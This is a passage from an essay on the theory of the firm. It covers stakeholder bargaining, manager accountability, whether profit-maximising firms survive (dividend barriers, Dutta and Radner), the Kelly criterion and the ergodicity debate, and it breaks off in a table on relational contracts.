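Adding these together gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 300, so the three would need $150,000 to keep every pair satisfied. They have only $120,000, so the core is empty.

If the three share equally, each gets $40,000, as they would under Nash's solution or the Shapley value. The engineer and the agent can then leave together and take $50,000 each. The financier, left with nothing, can offer the engineer $60,000 to come back and still keep $40,000. Now the agent has nothing and can offer the financier $50,000. This can go on indefinitely, and each two-person firm produces $20,000 less than the three could together.

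The core would not be empty if a pair could earn $80,000 or less, because equal shares would then satisfy everyone. Incorporation can reduce a pair's earnings to that level, since people who leave a company cannot take its machines and brand with them. But the harder it is for people to leave, the more easily their partners can demand better terms from them after they have invested. Making exit difficult therefore lowers the risk of unstable coalitions but discourages investment.

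Giving each group seats on the board can make coalitions more dangerous. If the engineer, the agent and the financier had one vote each and a majority could divide the income, any two could take the whole $120,000 without having to leave. This supports Blair and Stout's view that neither shareholders nor other stakeholders should control directors directly. Requiring unanimity would protect minorities, but Tirole warns that it leads to deadlock. He compares it to joint ventures, where a partner who has not studied a proposal will often block it if the partner who suggested it has different interests. He adds that requiring agreement may still be better than letting one side decide alone, which is quick but biased.

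### People with nothing to withhold

Suppose the factory can save $8 million a year by releasing waste that does $12 million of damage to its neighbours. The shareholders and workers gain by agreeing to release it, and the neighbours have no part in the bargaining. The neighbours might pay the factory more than $8 million to stop, but only if they could organise and raise the money. People who will live there in a hundred years cannot do either. The Shapley value gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing to what any group can produce, so it would give these future residents nothing.

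Bargaining can also treat its participants in ways that few would call fair. Suppose two partners do the same work and together earn $100,000 a year. During a dispute, one could earn $40,000 from other work and the other nothing. Working together therefore gains them $60,000, and splitting that gain equally gives the first partner $70,000 and the second $30,000. The bargaining model takes each partner's alternatives as given, whether they come from talent, luck or an unjust law.

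Attas (2004), in *A Moral Stakeholder Theory of the Firm*, argues that a moral theory must choose stakeholders on grounds such as need, desert or a special relationship, not their power to help or harm the firm. He proposes that stakeholders are people with much to lose if the firm fails. Long-serving employees with few other prospects qualify, but casual supermarket shoppers and investors who hold shares for a quick gain do not. For Attas, an older worker whom nobody else would hire has a stronger claim because of that lack of alternatives, even though it weakens the worker's position in bargaining.

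Neighbours harmed by a factory do not clearly qualify as stakeholders, since they might welcome its failure. Attas would protect them through the duty not to harm anyone, which binds every firm and person. He thinks any duty to future generations also falls on everyone, not specially on firms. He identifies who should count but does not say how to weigh stakeholders' conflicting claims, so his theory does not fully rank a firm's plans.

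Supporters of bargaining can answer that a society should correct unfair starting points before the negotiation begins. It could give neighbours a right to refuse pollution, or appoint someone to negotiate for future people. These measures would change the outcome without changing the bargaining model. But lawmakers would have to decide who deserves which rights, and they cannot derive that from a theory of bargaining.

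### Managers who answer to everyone

If directors decide on the stakeholders' behalf, someone has to check their decisions. Tirole complained that a manager can justify almost any action by pointing to some group it benefits. A manager could defend a wasteful acquisition because it saves a few jobs, or a contract with a brother-in-law because his production process is good for the environment. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2010) suspects that this freedom is partly why many managers like stakeholder theory.

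Pay cannot easily solve the problem, because a bonus for profit would lead managers to neglect the benefits to workers and customers that nobody can measure reliably. Tirole therefore expects a stakeholder firm to pay its managers a flat salary. They would still care about their reputations, but this would motivate them less when future employers cannot tell which of several goals a manager was pursuing.

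The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in 2020 that directors also have little reason to use such discretion for stakeholders. Shareholders elect directors and can replace them, and much of an executive's pay is in shares. Workers and customers usually have no comparable power. On this view, a promise to serve everyone makes managers less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable to anyone else, and may weaken public pressure for laws that would protect the other groups.

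But managers who must maximise market value also have considerable discretion. The plant manager, for example, may have to decide whether to spend $1 million on an overhaul when a breakdown next year would cost the owners $6 million in present value. The overhaul pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a breakdown by more than about 17 percentage points. A manager who wants to avoid the work can estimate a reduction of 10 points, and one who likes new machinery can estimate 20. Both can claim to be maximising market value, and a single year without a breakdown would not show which estimate was right.

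*Governance and Stakeholders* adds that share prices are an imperfect check because they move with investors' moods. It still concludes that shareholder value is a clearer standard than stakeholder welfare, and that a stakeholder standard gives insiders more room to enrich themselves. The comparison is fair if the duty to stakeholders is vague. A manager who must maximise market value can skew the estimates, but one with a vague duty to everybody can also choose how much each group counts.

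The objection is weaker when the groups negotiate for themselves, because the manager then does not choose the weights. A union can reject a poor offer, and a lender can refuse to renew a loan. Directors who decide on everyone's behalf need a rule that outsiders can check, such as maximising the combined value of shares and tradable customer and employee rights, as Magill and colleagues proposed.

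## Why paying owners the most leads to eventual ruin

One defence of profit maximisation is that competition eliminates every other kind of firm. This defence does not require that managers intend to maximise profit or that doing so serves anyone well. Armen Alchian proposed a version of this market selection argument in 1950, and Milton Friedman gave its best-known statement in 1953. Friedman wrote that a business that happens to maximise returns will prosper and gain the means to expand, while any other will tend to lose resources and can last only by "the addition of resources from outside". If he was right, economists may treat firms as profit maximisers whatever their managers think they are doing.

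Alchian made the weaker claim that the mark of success is "positive profits, not maximum profits" (quoted in Luo 2009, *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*). A firm has to avoid running out of money, and it may do so by luck.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm whose earnings fluctuate and which fails when its capital runs out. They proved that a firm which maximises its expected discounted payouts to owners will fail in finite time with probability one. Many other policies give a firm some chance of lasting for ever and still pay investors an acceptable return.

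Dutta and Radner measure profit by what owners receive rather than what the firm earns, and their result depends on this choice. They make it because a manager who maximised expected earnings would never pay investors anything. A payout adds nothing to earnings and brings ruin closer, so withholding all payouts would also give the firm its best chance of survival.

### How much capital to keep

Actuaries had faced the same choice in insurance. From 1903 onwards, they judged an insurer mainly by its probability of ruin. Albrecher and Thonhauser explain in *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance* that, in the standard model, the surplus of an insurer that escapes ruin grows without limit, which is unrealistic. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed judging an insurer instead by the expected discounted dividends it pays before ruin. He worked out how to maximise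 these dividends for a company whose surplus rises or falls by one unit at a time.

The best policy is a barrier. The company pays nothing while its capital is below a level *b\** and pays out everything above it. Gerber and Shiu, in *On Optimal Dividends*, give the formula for a company whose capital moves continuously. Let μ be its average earnings per year, σ² the variance of those earnings and δ the owners' discount rate. Define

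*r* = (−μ + √(μ² + 2δσ²))/σ² and *s* = (−μ − √(μ² + 2δσ²))/σ².

The barrier is then

*b\** = [2/(*r* − *s*)] × ln(−*s*/*r*).

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, so it loses money in about three years out of ten. Its owners discount the future at 5 per cent. Capital kept in the firm earns nothing extra and only absorbs losses. With μ = 1, σ² = 4 and δ = 0.05, *r* is 0.046, *s* is −0.546 and *b\** is about $8.4 million.

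The barrier exists because the owners go without a dollar for every dollar the firm keeps. When the firm is nearly broke, an extra dollar of capital adds $8.12 to the value of future payouts, since it may prevent the firm's collapse. The extra dollar adds $1.60 when capital is $4 million and $1 when capital is $8.4 million, and above that level the owners would rather have the money.

The same barrier makes ruin certain. Capital never rises above $8.4 million, so a long enough run of losses can always exhaust it. Each time capital returns to the barrier, it has some chance of falling to zero before coming back. If that chance were one in a thousand, the firm would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand such cycles, but only a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. If a firm pays out less than it earns on average, its capital tends to grow without such a limit, and later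 runs of losses become less and less likely to exhaust it.

Ruin is certain, but it costs the owners surprisingly little. A firm with capital of *b\** is worth μ/δ, a formula Gerber and Shiu call intriguing. Here that is $20 million, the same as the value of a guaranteed $1 million a year for ever. The payouts will eventually stop, but a firm with capital of *b\** is expected to last another 121 years, and a dollar due then is worth about a quarter of a cent today.

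The table compares policies for a firm that starts with $8.4 million. The values follow from formulas in the two papers.

| Policy | Value of expected payouts ($ million) | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above $4 million | 13.7 | Certain ruin, after 9 years on average |
| Pay out everything above $8.4 million | 20.0 | Certain ruin, after 121 years on average |
| Pay out everything above $12 million | 18.2 | Certain ruin, after about 790 years on average |
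| Pay out everything above $16 million | 15.3 | Certain ruin, after about 5,900 years on average |
| Pay out $0.9 million a year, whatever happens | 14.2 | 34 per cent chance of lasting for ever |
| Pay out $0.9 million a year only while capital is above $4.9 million | 15.1 | 60 per cent chance of lasting for ever |

The constant payout's survival chance comes from a simple formula. If the firm starts with capital *y* and pays out *w* a year, where *w* is less than μ, it lasts for ever with probability

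1 − exp[−2(μ − *w*)*y*/σ²].

A constant payout is a crude way to survive, because the firm keeps paying owners when it can least afford to. Suspending the payout while capital is low improves both the owners' return and the firm's chances of survival (last row of the table).

A firm with a better chance of lasting for ever can also be more likely to fail within a period that people care about. The firm with the constant payout has about a 44 per cent chance of failing within the first 50 years, compared with about 33 per cent for the profit maximiser. The profit maximiser is more likely to still be in business until about year 90. A firm with a $16 million barrier is certain to fail eventually, but for practical purposes it is the safest in the table.

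How soon the profit maximiser fails depends heavily on how variable its earnings are and how much its owners discount the future. If the standard deviation of its earnings were $3 million instead of $2 million, it would keep more capital ($12 million) but still last only 48 years on average. If the owners discounted the future at 2 per cent instead of 5, they would set the barrier at $12.2 million, and the firm would last nearly 900 years on average. Much of the danger therefore comes from the owners' impatience.

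### More risk as capital grows

Dutta and Radner also let the firm choose how risky its business is. When its capital is close to zero, the profit maximiser picks the activity with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as would a manager who cared only about survival. As capital grows, the profit maximiser accepts more variance in return for higher average earnings. At the barrier, it picks the activity with the highest average earnings, however risky.

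Suppose the firm can switch freely between its usual business and a more cautious one that earns half as much on average ($0.5 million a year) with a quarter of the variance (a standard deviation of $1 million). The best policy is to run the cautious business while capital is below about $2.6 million and the usual business above that level. Because the firm can switch to the safer business when capital is low, it needs less capital, and the barrier falls from $8.4 million to $7.8 million.

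A loss near zero could end all future payouts, so owners want to avoid it. At the barrier, a small loss costs them about as much as an equal gain brings them, so they have no reason to give up earnings for safety. A profit maximiser is therefore careful only when it is already in danger. (The model has no lenders. Owners who could leave creditors with the losses might prefer to gamble when the firm was nearly broke.)

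### Who funds a firm that does not maximise

The second part of the market selection argument is that investors will refuse to fund any firm that does not maximise profit. Dutta and Radner assume that investors care only about expected returns, which should favour the argument, but they find that a founder with an unusually good business can still raise money without maximising profit.

Suppose a founder raises $10 million, spends $1.6 million on setting up and keeps $8.4 million as capital. If the firm maximises payouts, those payouts are worth $20 million. Investors who put the same $10 million into other firms would get payouts worth $15 million, so the founder needs to promise them only three-quarters of her firm's payouts. She could take the remaining quarter as income or leave it in the firm, which would then build up a reserve of about $32 million, on average, by the time the payout-maximising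 firm would have failed. By then her investors would have received everything they were promised. She could from then on pay out a fixed amount below average earnings, and the firm would have a chance of lasting for ever.

This freedom exists only if the firm can earn more than investors require. Everyone who raised funds would have to maximise if the best available business could absorb all the investors' money, or if anyone could copy that business instantly and without limit. Dutta and Radner think businesses normally differ enough to leave some founders room to choose, and they show that even a short delay in copying is sufficient.

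They then suppose that new firms open at regular intervals. The number of profit maximisers levels off, because old ones fail about as fast as new ones open. Firms that will never fail keep accumulating, so profit maximisers become a negligible share of the total. But this can take a very long time. If 100 profit maximisers and 100 constant payers like those in the table opened every year, the profit maximisers would level off at about 12,100. The constant payers that will never fail would increase by 34 a year, so they would take about 350 years to reach that number, and few industries stay the same for that long.

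Counting firms may also be a misleading way to judge which kinds matter most in the economy. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive eventually make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### Refinancing, takeovers and growth

The most doubtful assumption is that a firm closes when its money runs out. If the example firm ran out of money, investors could recreate a business worth $20 million by putting in $8.4 million of new capital. They would gain $11.6 million, less legal fees and other costs, so they would let the firm close only if those costs exceeded $11.6 million.

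Dutta and Radner reply that the best payout policy is still a barrier when investors can refinance the firm. The firm is still certain to run out of money, and then either it closes or investors rescue it again and again. If each rescue costs more than the one before, they will eventually give up. The theorem still holds, but it has less practical significance, because a firm that its investors rescue cheaply has not failed in any sense that matters to its workers or customers. The reply also reverses Friedman's claim, since the profit maximiser in this model is the firm that needs outside resources.

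Investors may also have reasons other than fees to refuse a rescue. If they cannot tell a poor manager from an unlucky one, they may do best to dismiss any manager whose losses pass a set limit. A manager who pays out everything above a barrier will reach that limit sooner or later.

Takeovers threaten the firms that the theorem favours. Suppose a firm has built up $30 million of capital and still pays out a constant $0.9 million a year. Its shares are worth about $18 million, which is less than the cash it holds. A buyer could withdraw $21.6 million at once and run the rest as a profit-maximising firm worth another $20 million. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers for later work, but they expect the threat to limit such hoards but not always eliminate them, because a hostile bid is expensive and may drive away managers and staff whose skills the firm needs.

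The firm's own managers may be a greater danger to the reserve. Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with plenty of cash and no good projects tend to waste it on empire building and vanity projects. Under this theory, as Oprea describes it in *Free cash flow and takeover threats*, the possibility of a takeover reduces the waste. In Dutta and Radner's model, retained cash is always available to absorb losses. If managers waste it, the owners have given up payouts without making the firm any safer.

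The theorem also assumes decreasing returns: each extra dollar of capital eventually earns less per year than the interest rate. Without that limit, owners would lose nothing by leaving money in the firm, and there would be no reason to set a barrier. Dutta and Radner consider this assumption unavoidable because with constant or increasing returns the maximum profit is either zero or infinite. A firm that can reinvest at a constant rate of return faces a different problem, which is how to compound wealth. But steady reinvestment is not always enough for survival. *Capitalism's Growth Imperative* finds that a competitive firm that aims only to keep its capital constant is practically certain to go bankrupt in the long run.

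### Models in which profit maximisers survive

Other models of selection come closer to Friedman's conclusion. In the model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), each firm has one owner, cannot borrow, grows only by reinvesting its revenue and faces no random losses. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return than the other, the less profitable firm's share of the economy's capital shrinks to zero.

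Differences in owners' patience can reverse this outcome. Suppose one firm earns 10 per cent a year and its owner reinvests 90 per cent of the proceeds, while a second firm earns 8 per cent and its owner reinvests 95 per cent. The more profitable firm shrinks by 1 per cent a year, while the less profitable one grows by 2.6 per cent. An inefficient firm can also survive if it is the only producer of something people need, because the price of its product would rise without limit as the firm shrank.

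Blume and Easley's result and Dutta and Radner's can both hold, though they seem to conflict, because each pair uses the word "profit" for a different decision. For Blume and Easley, a profit maximiser gets the most revenue from whatever money it has to spend on inputs, and its owner decides separately how much to take out. For Dutta and Radner, deciding how much to take out is the main part of profit maximisation. A firm is less likely to survive if it wastes inputs or if it pays its owners too much too soon.

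Even selection for efficient firms can fail when prices move. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same input into different mixtures of two goods. Two of the firms could together outproduce any combination that includes the others. But when consumers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, a little too much of one good makes its price collapse. The efficient firms' capital then swings up and down instead of settling at the right level, and in the extreme case both disappear, leaving only the inefficient ones. In simulations, a newcomer with one of the efficient methods loses its money even if it starts with a third of all the capital. Merging the two efficient firms would prevent this, because a single owner would divide the capital between them correctly.

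Blume and Easley also add a market in which investors can put money into any firm. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund a firm that fails to maximise, so no selection takes place. If some forecast badly, they may keep an unprofitable firm going, and they don't always lose their wealth by doing so.

Luo gives the strongest support for the selection argument. In Luo's model, firms enter an industry one at a time, and chance permanently fixes each firm's output. A firm leaves when its accumulated profits fall below zero. As more firms enter, prices fall until only a firm with the best technology, the most favourable demand and exactly the right output can avoid losses. The survivors look like profit maximisers, although none of them chose its output. This happens only if each firm is tiny relative to the market and the cost of entry is low.

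Luo's firms pay their owners nothing, and their only random losses come from the effect of new entrants on their prices. The model therefore shows that competition can hurt a firm that produces the wrong amount, but it cannot show whether competition hurts a firm that keeps too much capital. Blume and Easley acknowledge that their model has no random shocks, and note that in Dutta and Radner's model, which includes uncertainty, the best rules for survival differ from those that maximise expected profit.

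### Who loses when the firm fails

People tend to treat a firm's survival as the same thing as its owners' gain. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, gave volunteers a version of de Finetti's problem. Each had an account whose balance moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up than down. They set a barrier, and the computer paid them any balance above it. Bankruptcy ended the payments for that round, but they kept what they had already been paid. Each round also ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account was lost.

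The volunteers moved decisively towards the most profitable barrier when it also gave a high chance of survival, but they persistently kept too much cash in the account when profit and survival conflicted sharply. Ordinary caution about money does not explain this because, as Oprea points out, cash in the account is still at risk, whereas withdrawn cash is safe. An extremely cautious person would have emptied the account immediately, gone bankrupt for certain and faced no risk. The typical volunteer could have earned more on average, with less risk, by lowering the barrier to the most profitable level. Oprea concludes that people mistakenly associate a high chance of survival with safe earnings.

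The same distinction applies to shareholders. The profit-maximising firm in the example pays its owners an average of $130 million before it fails, on capital of $8.4 million. They can spend that money or invest it in other firms. The firm's failure ends their payouts, but they allowed for that when they chose the policy, and every other policy was worth less to them. A theorem that such firms always fail eventually therefore does not prove that their owners made a mistake.

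When a firm fails, workers and suppliers lose investments that are worth little elsewhere, and the owners' payouts do not compensate them. Suppose they would lose $20 million. If the firm pays out everything above $8.4 million, the expected cost of that loss today is about $2.5 million at a 5 per cent discount rate. A manager who maximised the owners' payouts minus this cost would raise the payout barrier to about $10 million, and the firm would last about 280 years on average instead of 121. The owners would lose about $0.5 million in value, and the expected cost to workers and suppliers would fall by $1.3 million. Ruin would still be certain, because a loss centuries away has almost no weight at that discount rate.

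The parties could reach the same result by bargaining. Workers and suppliers could offer the owners $0.9 million in lower wages and prices in return for the higher barrier, and both sides would gain. But the owners could accept the concessions and later pay out the extra reserve, a form of hold-up, so the workers and suppliers would need an enforceable limit on payouts, like those lenders often write into their contracts.

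## Reinvested wealth and the cost of maximising its expected value

A firm that pays its owners everything above a fixed reserve will eventually run out of money. If an agent instead reinvests all its gains, its gains and losses multiply rather than add, so one large loss can cancel many good years. The policy with the highest expected wealth may then make the agent almost certain to go broke.

### How much to stake on a good bet

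Suppose an agent starts with $100 and can repeatedly bet any part of its money at even odds, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each time. If it stakes everything each round, its money doubles with probability 0.6 and disappears with probability 0.4. This strategy maximises expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per round and reaches $619 after ten rounds. But the agent has money left only if it wins all ten bets. It has a 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of ending with $102,400 and a 99.4 per cent chance of ending with nothing.

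Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out which stake makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the agent always stakes a fraction *f* of what it has, then *W* wins and *L* losses multiply its wealth by

(1 + *f*)<sup>*W*</sup>(1 − *f*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

Over a long series, the share of bets that the agent wins settles at the probability of winning, *p*. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows each round by an average of

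*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The growth rate *g* is highest where its derivative is zero. This happens when *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. With *p* = 0.6, the best stake is 20 per cent and *g* is 0.0201, or growth of about 2 per cent a round. Economists call this policy the Kelly criterion.

| Share staked each round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Chance of ending with less than $50 |
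|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $724 | $450 | 2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | $5,050 | $749 | 9 per cent |
| 40 per cent | $220,000 | $78 | 46 per cent |
| 100 per cent | $8.3 billion | $0 | Almost 100 per cent |

Raising the stake from 20 to 40 per cent makes average wealth far larger, but the typical agent then loses money even though the bet is favourable.

Kelly used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He stressed that this reasoning had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. Kelly also accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

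### Averages over people and over time

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, describe a repeated bet in which heads raises a person's wealth by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. After two tosses, $100 has become $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four outcomes are losses. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical person loses about 5 per cent a toss while the average rises by 5 per cent. The average rises because a shrinking minority of people are very lucky.

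People can receive close to the average if they share their results. Suppose several people each toss their own coin, then pool their money and divide it equally before the next toss. Alone, each loses 5.1 per cent a toss in the long run. Two people who pool lose 0.2 per cent, and three gain 1.6 per cent. *Coordination without communication* (2026) describes Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou's general result that pooling reduces fluctuations and that each member's long-run growth approaches the growth of the average as the group gets larger. Pooling would not help if everyone's coin always landed the same way.

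Kelly's guarantee applies to a single sequence of bets, so it is relevant to someone who cannot pool with others. In an endless game, an agent that stakes 20 per cent will eventually get ahead of an agent that always stakes some other share, and stay ahead, with probability one. There is no fixed number of rounds by which this must happen. The agent staking 20 per cent has about a 70 per cent chance of being ahead of one staking 10 per cent after 100 rounds, and about a 94 per cent chance after 1,000.

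The guarantee also does not limit losses. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) reports 1,000 simulations of an investor who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake. With Kelly's stakes, the median final wealth was $17,269 and the lowest was $18. With half those stakes, the median was $8,043, but the lowest was $145.

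### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson was the best-known critic of treating Kelly's rule as right for everyone. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), a reprint of his 1971 article, he agreed that someone who follows the rule is virtually certain to end up richer than someone who doesn't after a long enough series, but denied that this makes the rule best for people with other attitudes to risk.

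His argument uses expected utility theory, in which a person chooses the plan whose possible levels of wealth have the highest average utility. In a standard family of utility functions, a parameter γ measures aversion to risk, and γ = 1 corresponds to the logarithm of wealth. For the 60 per cent bet, the best stake satisfies

(1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*) = 1.5<sup>1/γ</sup>.

A person with γ = 1 stakes 20 per cent, which is the Kelly stake. Someone with γ = 2 stakes 10 per cent, and someone with γ = 0.5 stakes 38 per cent. These percentages are the same for one bet or a million, so a longer series doesn't move the other two people closer to the Kelly stake.

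With γ = 2, utility is −1 divided by wealth. Falling from $100 to $50 then lowers utility by as much as rising from $100 to an unlimited fortune would raise it. Someone with this utility function can know that a 20 per cent stake will almost certainly leave them richer and still refuse it, because it makes the rare bad outcomes worse.

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, show that in a long series of bets, a person with any γ other than 1 makes the same choices as a Kelly investor with the wrong probabilities. In the example, the person with γ = 2 bets as if the chance of winning were 55 per cent, and the person with γ = 0.5 as if it were 69 per cent. The longer the series, the less likely each person is to win that share of bets, but their best stake still depends on it. Neither person would give up even a small fraction of long-run growth for a perfect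 forecast of how many bets they would win. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether it is sensible to care so much about such unlikely events.

Ziemba accepts Samuelson's points as theory but defends the Kelly rule for investors who want long-run growth, often with smaller stakes than the rule prescribes, for safety. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) similarly treats Samuelson's criticism as an objection to using the rule for every investor, not to Kelly's mathematics.

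### Should growth replace utility?

Peters and his colleagues go further than Kelly, arguing that an expected value matters to people only if they can share results with a large group, or if the quantity is *ergodic*, meaning that its expected value matches what happens to one person over time. Wealth that multiplies is not ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore propose to define rationality as maximising the growth of wealth over time, without any utility function.

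On this view, people who seem to prefer safety are responding to the way their wealth changes. If gains add up, as they do for Kelly's dollar-a-week gambler, maximising expected winnings also maximises growth over time. If gains multiply, growth is highest when the expected logarithm of wealth is highest. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extended this to other cases and proved that for every invertible utility function there is some wealth process in which maximising expected utility also maximises growth. They predict that the same person will take different risks when the process changes, and cite an experiment by David Meder and colleagues in support.

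Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility is a way to rank uncertain prospects, including ones that a person faces only once, and was never meant to be something a person receives. It needs no assumption about averages over time. They also question the experiment, in which participants made 312 choices in each part but only ten, picked at random, affected their pay. The effect of any choice was harder to judge when gains multiplied, and this alone could have made people more cautious.

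They add a counterexample with a starting wealth of $10,000 and three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10<sup>200,000</sup>. B has a 99.97 per cent chance of leaving $10 million. The possible disaster gives B the lower average growth rate, yet almost everyone would choose B. Over 100,000 rounds, the disaster would almost certainly happen and A would be the better choice. The growth rate is therefore a poor guide when the game is too short for rare outcomes to be likely.

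Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on the standard problem of how much of one's wealth to hold in shares. If shares earn an average of 5 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the growth rule is to borrow enough to hold 125 per cent of one's wealth in shares. Under expected utility theory, the figure is 125 per cent divided by the person's risk aversion, γ, so someone with γ = 2.5 holds half their wealth in shares. Toda objects that the growth rule gives no answer once people also earn wages and decide how much to spend each year. That is a serious gap, but the charge of pseudoscience is excessive, since Toda agrees that the rule for holding shares is testable.

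Matthew Ford and John Kay argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the new theory is the old growth rule with a different justification, and that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen, Connaughton and colleagues (2023) replied that Ford and Kay were wrong to think the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains.

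The two sides have not moved much closer since. Peters and Adamou published a textbook in June 2025 that begins with the same coin toss, and the Santa Fe Institute, where Peters is a professor, presents their approach as a "third way" between expected utility theory and its critics. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to game theory by giving players a stock of capital and treating each game as one decision in a long sequence.

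Peters and his colleagues have a strong case against maximising expected wealth when gains compound and people cannot pool their wealth. Their case against maximising expected utility is much weaker, because expected utility allows people to be as cautious as they like. We can calculate which stake makes a typical fortune grow fastest, but this does not prove that a person who accepts slower growth for more safety is making a mistake.

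### Who ends up owning the market

Investors who maximise growth may still come to dominate a market, whether or not everyone should copy them. Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume investors maximise expected utility and have correct beliefs. In 1992 they had studied which investors would end up with the wealth if they traded repeatedly and reinvested.

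Suppose each year has a 60 per cent chance of being dry and is otherwise wet, and investors can buy claims that pay out in a dry year or claims that pay out in a wet one. One investor always puts 60 per cent of her money into dry-year claims and 40 per cent into wet-year claims. This is Kelly's rule for a bettor who can cover every outcome without paying a fee. Another investor splits his money 80 to 20. Both pay the same prices, so his wealth relative to hers rises by a third in a dry year and halves in a wet one. In the long run, his relative wealth shrinks by about 10 per cent a year. An investor who maximised expected wealth would put everything into whichever claim was cheaper relative to its probability, and would go broke the first time that claim failed to pay.

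Blume and Easley proved that if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, an investor who has correct beliefs and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth eventually holds almost all the wealth in the market, unless others invest in the same way. A rational investor with a different attitude to risk can therefore end up with less wealth than someone who follows this rule by accident.

The condition about saving is essential because, as with firms, a less successful investor who reinvests more can outgrow a better one. In later models, investors choose how much to save. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that when markets are complete and investors are equally patient, those with the most accurate predictions survive, even if they don't share Kelly's attitude to risk.

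The result also depends on complete markets and on competition. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, found that a monopolist with inaccurate beliefs can keep making profits indefinitely unless its errors are extreme. If a firm with accurate beliefs enters the market, the monopolist's long-run profit falls to zero.

### Which outcome to maximise

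An agent that reinvests its earnings needs a more specific objective than acquiring the most resources. In the 60 per cent bet, it maximises its average wealth by staking everything each round, and its median wealth by staking 20 per cent. The stake that gives it the best chance of staying solvent depends on what it owes. An agent with $100 that must repay $50 after 100 rounds can guarantee payment by never betting. If it must repay $150, never betting guarantees default, whereas staking 10 per cent gives it an 87 per cent chance of paying.

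When the agent acts for other people, the right choice depends on how exposed those people are to its failure. Shareholders who spread their money evenly over hundreds of companies, and keep rebalancing it, are close to Peters and Adamou's pooling group. If the companies' risks are independent, these shareholders may want each company to maximise its expected value, even if most of the companies fail. A founder with all her savings in one company, or a worker whose skills are useful only there, cannot average its results with those of other companies. They have good reason to want the company to risk less, even if that lowers its expected value.

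## When a patient maximiser keeps faith with stakeholders

A manager who cares only about the owners' wealth may still have a reason to treat workers well, because the firm will need their effort again next year. Jensen answers stakeholder theory with what he calls enlightened value maximisation, under which managers take account of employees, customers and suppliers much as stakeholder theory recommends, because a firm that mistreats people it depends on loses value in the long run. When the groups' interests conflict, the manager chooses whatever adds most to the firm's long-run value, so the firm should spend another dollar on its workers only if this adds at least a dollar to its value.

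If Jensen is right, a far-sighted maximiser and a firm that bargains with its stakeholders will often behave alike. The hardest cases involve implicit contracts, promises that both sides understand but no court will enforce. Toyota's factories, for example, rely on workers to suggest improvements, some of which could make their own jobs unnecessary. Workers have little reason to suggest improvements if they expect managers to respond with layoffs. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, doubt that a formal contract could specify what each side should do.

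### A repeated game of trust

Gibbons and Henderson explain such promises with a game devised by the economist David Kreps. A worker first decides whether to trust a firm, perhaps by learning skills that are useful only there. If the worker refuses, both get 0. If the worker trusts the firm and it keeps its word, both get 1. If it breaks its word, the firm gets 2 and the worker loses 1. A firm that plays once and wants the most for itself will break its word. The worker can foresee this and refuses, so both get 0.

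They can do better if they expect to play many times. Suppose the worker trusts the firm as long as it has always kept its word, and never again after one breach. Let *G* be the firm's one-off gain from breaking its word and *V* the amount it earns each year from being trusted. Let δ be the present value of a dollar due next year, allowing for both interest and the chance that the firm closes first. The firm keeps its word if

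*G* ≤ *V*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δ*V*/(1 − δ),

or equivalently if δ is at least *G*/(*G* + *V*).

Suppose a firm has led its workers to expect retirement benefits that no contract guarantees. It could save $30 million at any time by cancelling the benefits they have earned. The workers would then do only what their contracts require, which would cost the firm $4 million a year starting the following year. The firm keeps its promise if δ is at least 30/34, or about 0.88. The table is for owners who value a dollar due next year at 95 cents if they are certain to receive it.

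| Yearly chance of closure | δ | Value of the workers' trust ($ million) | Does the firm keep its promise? |
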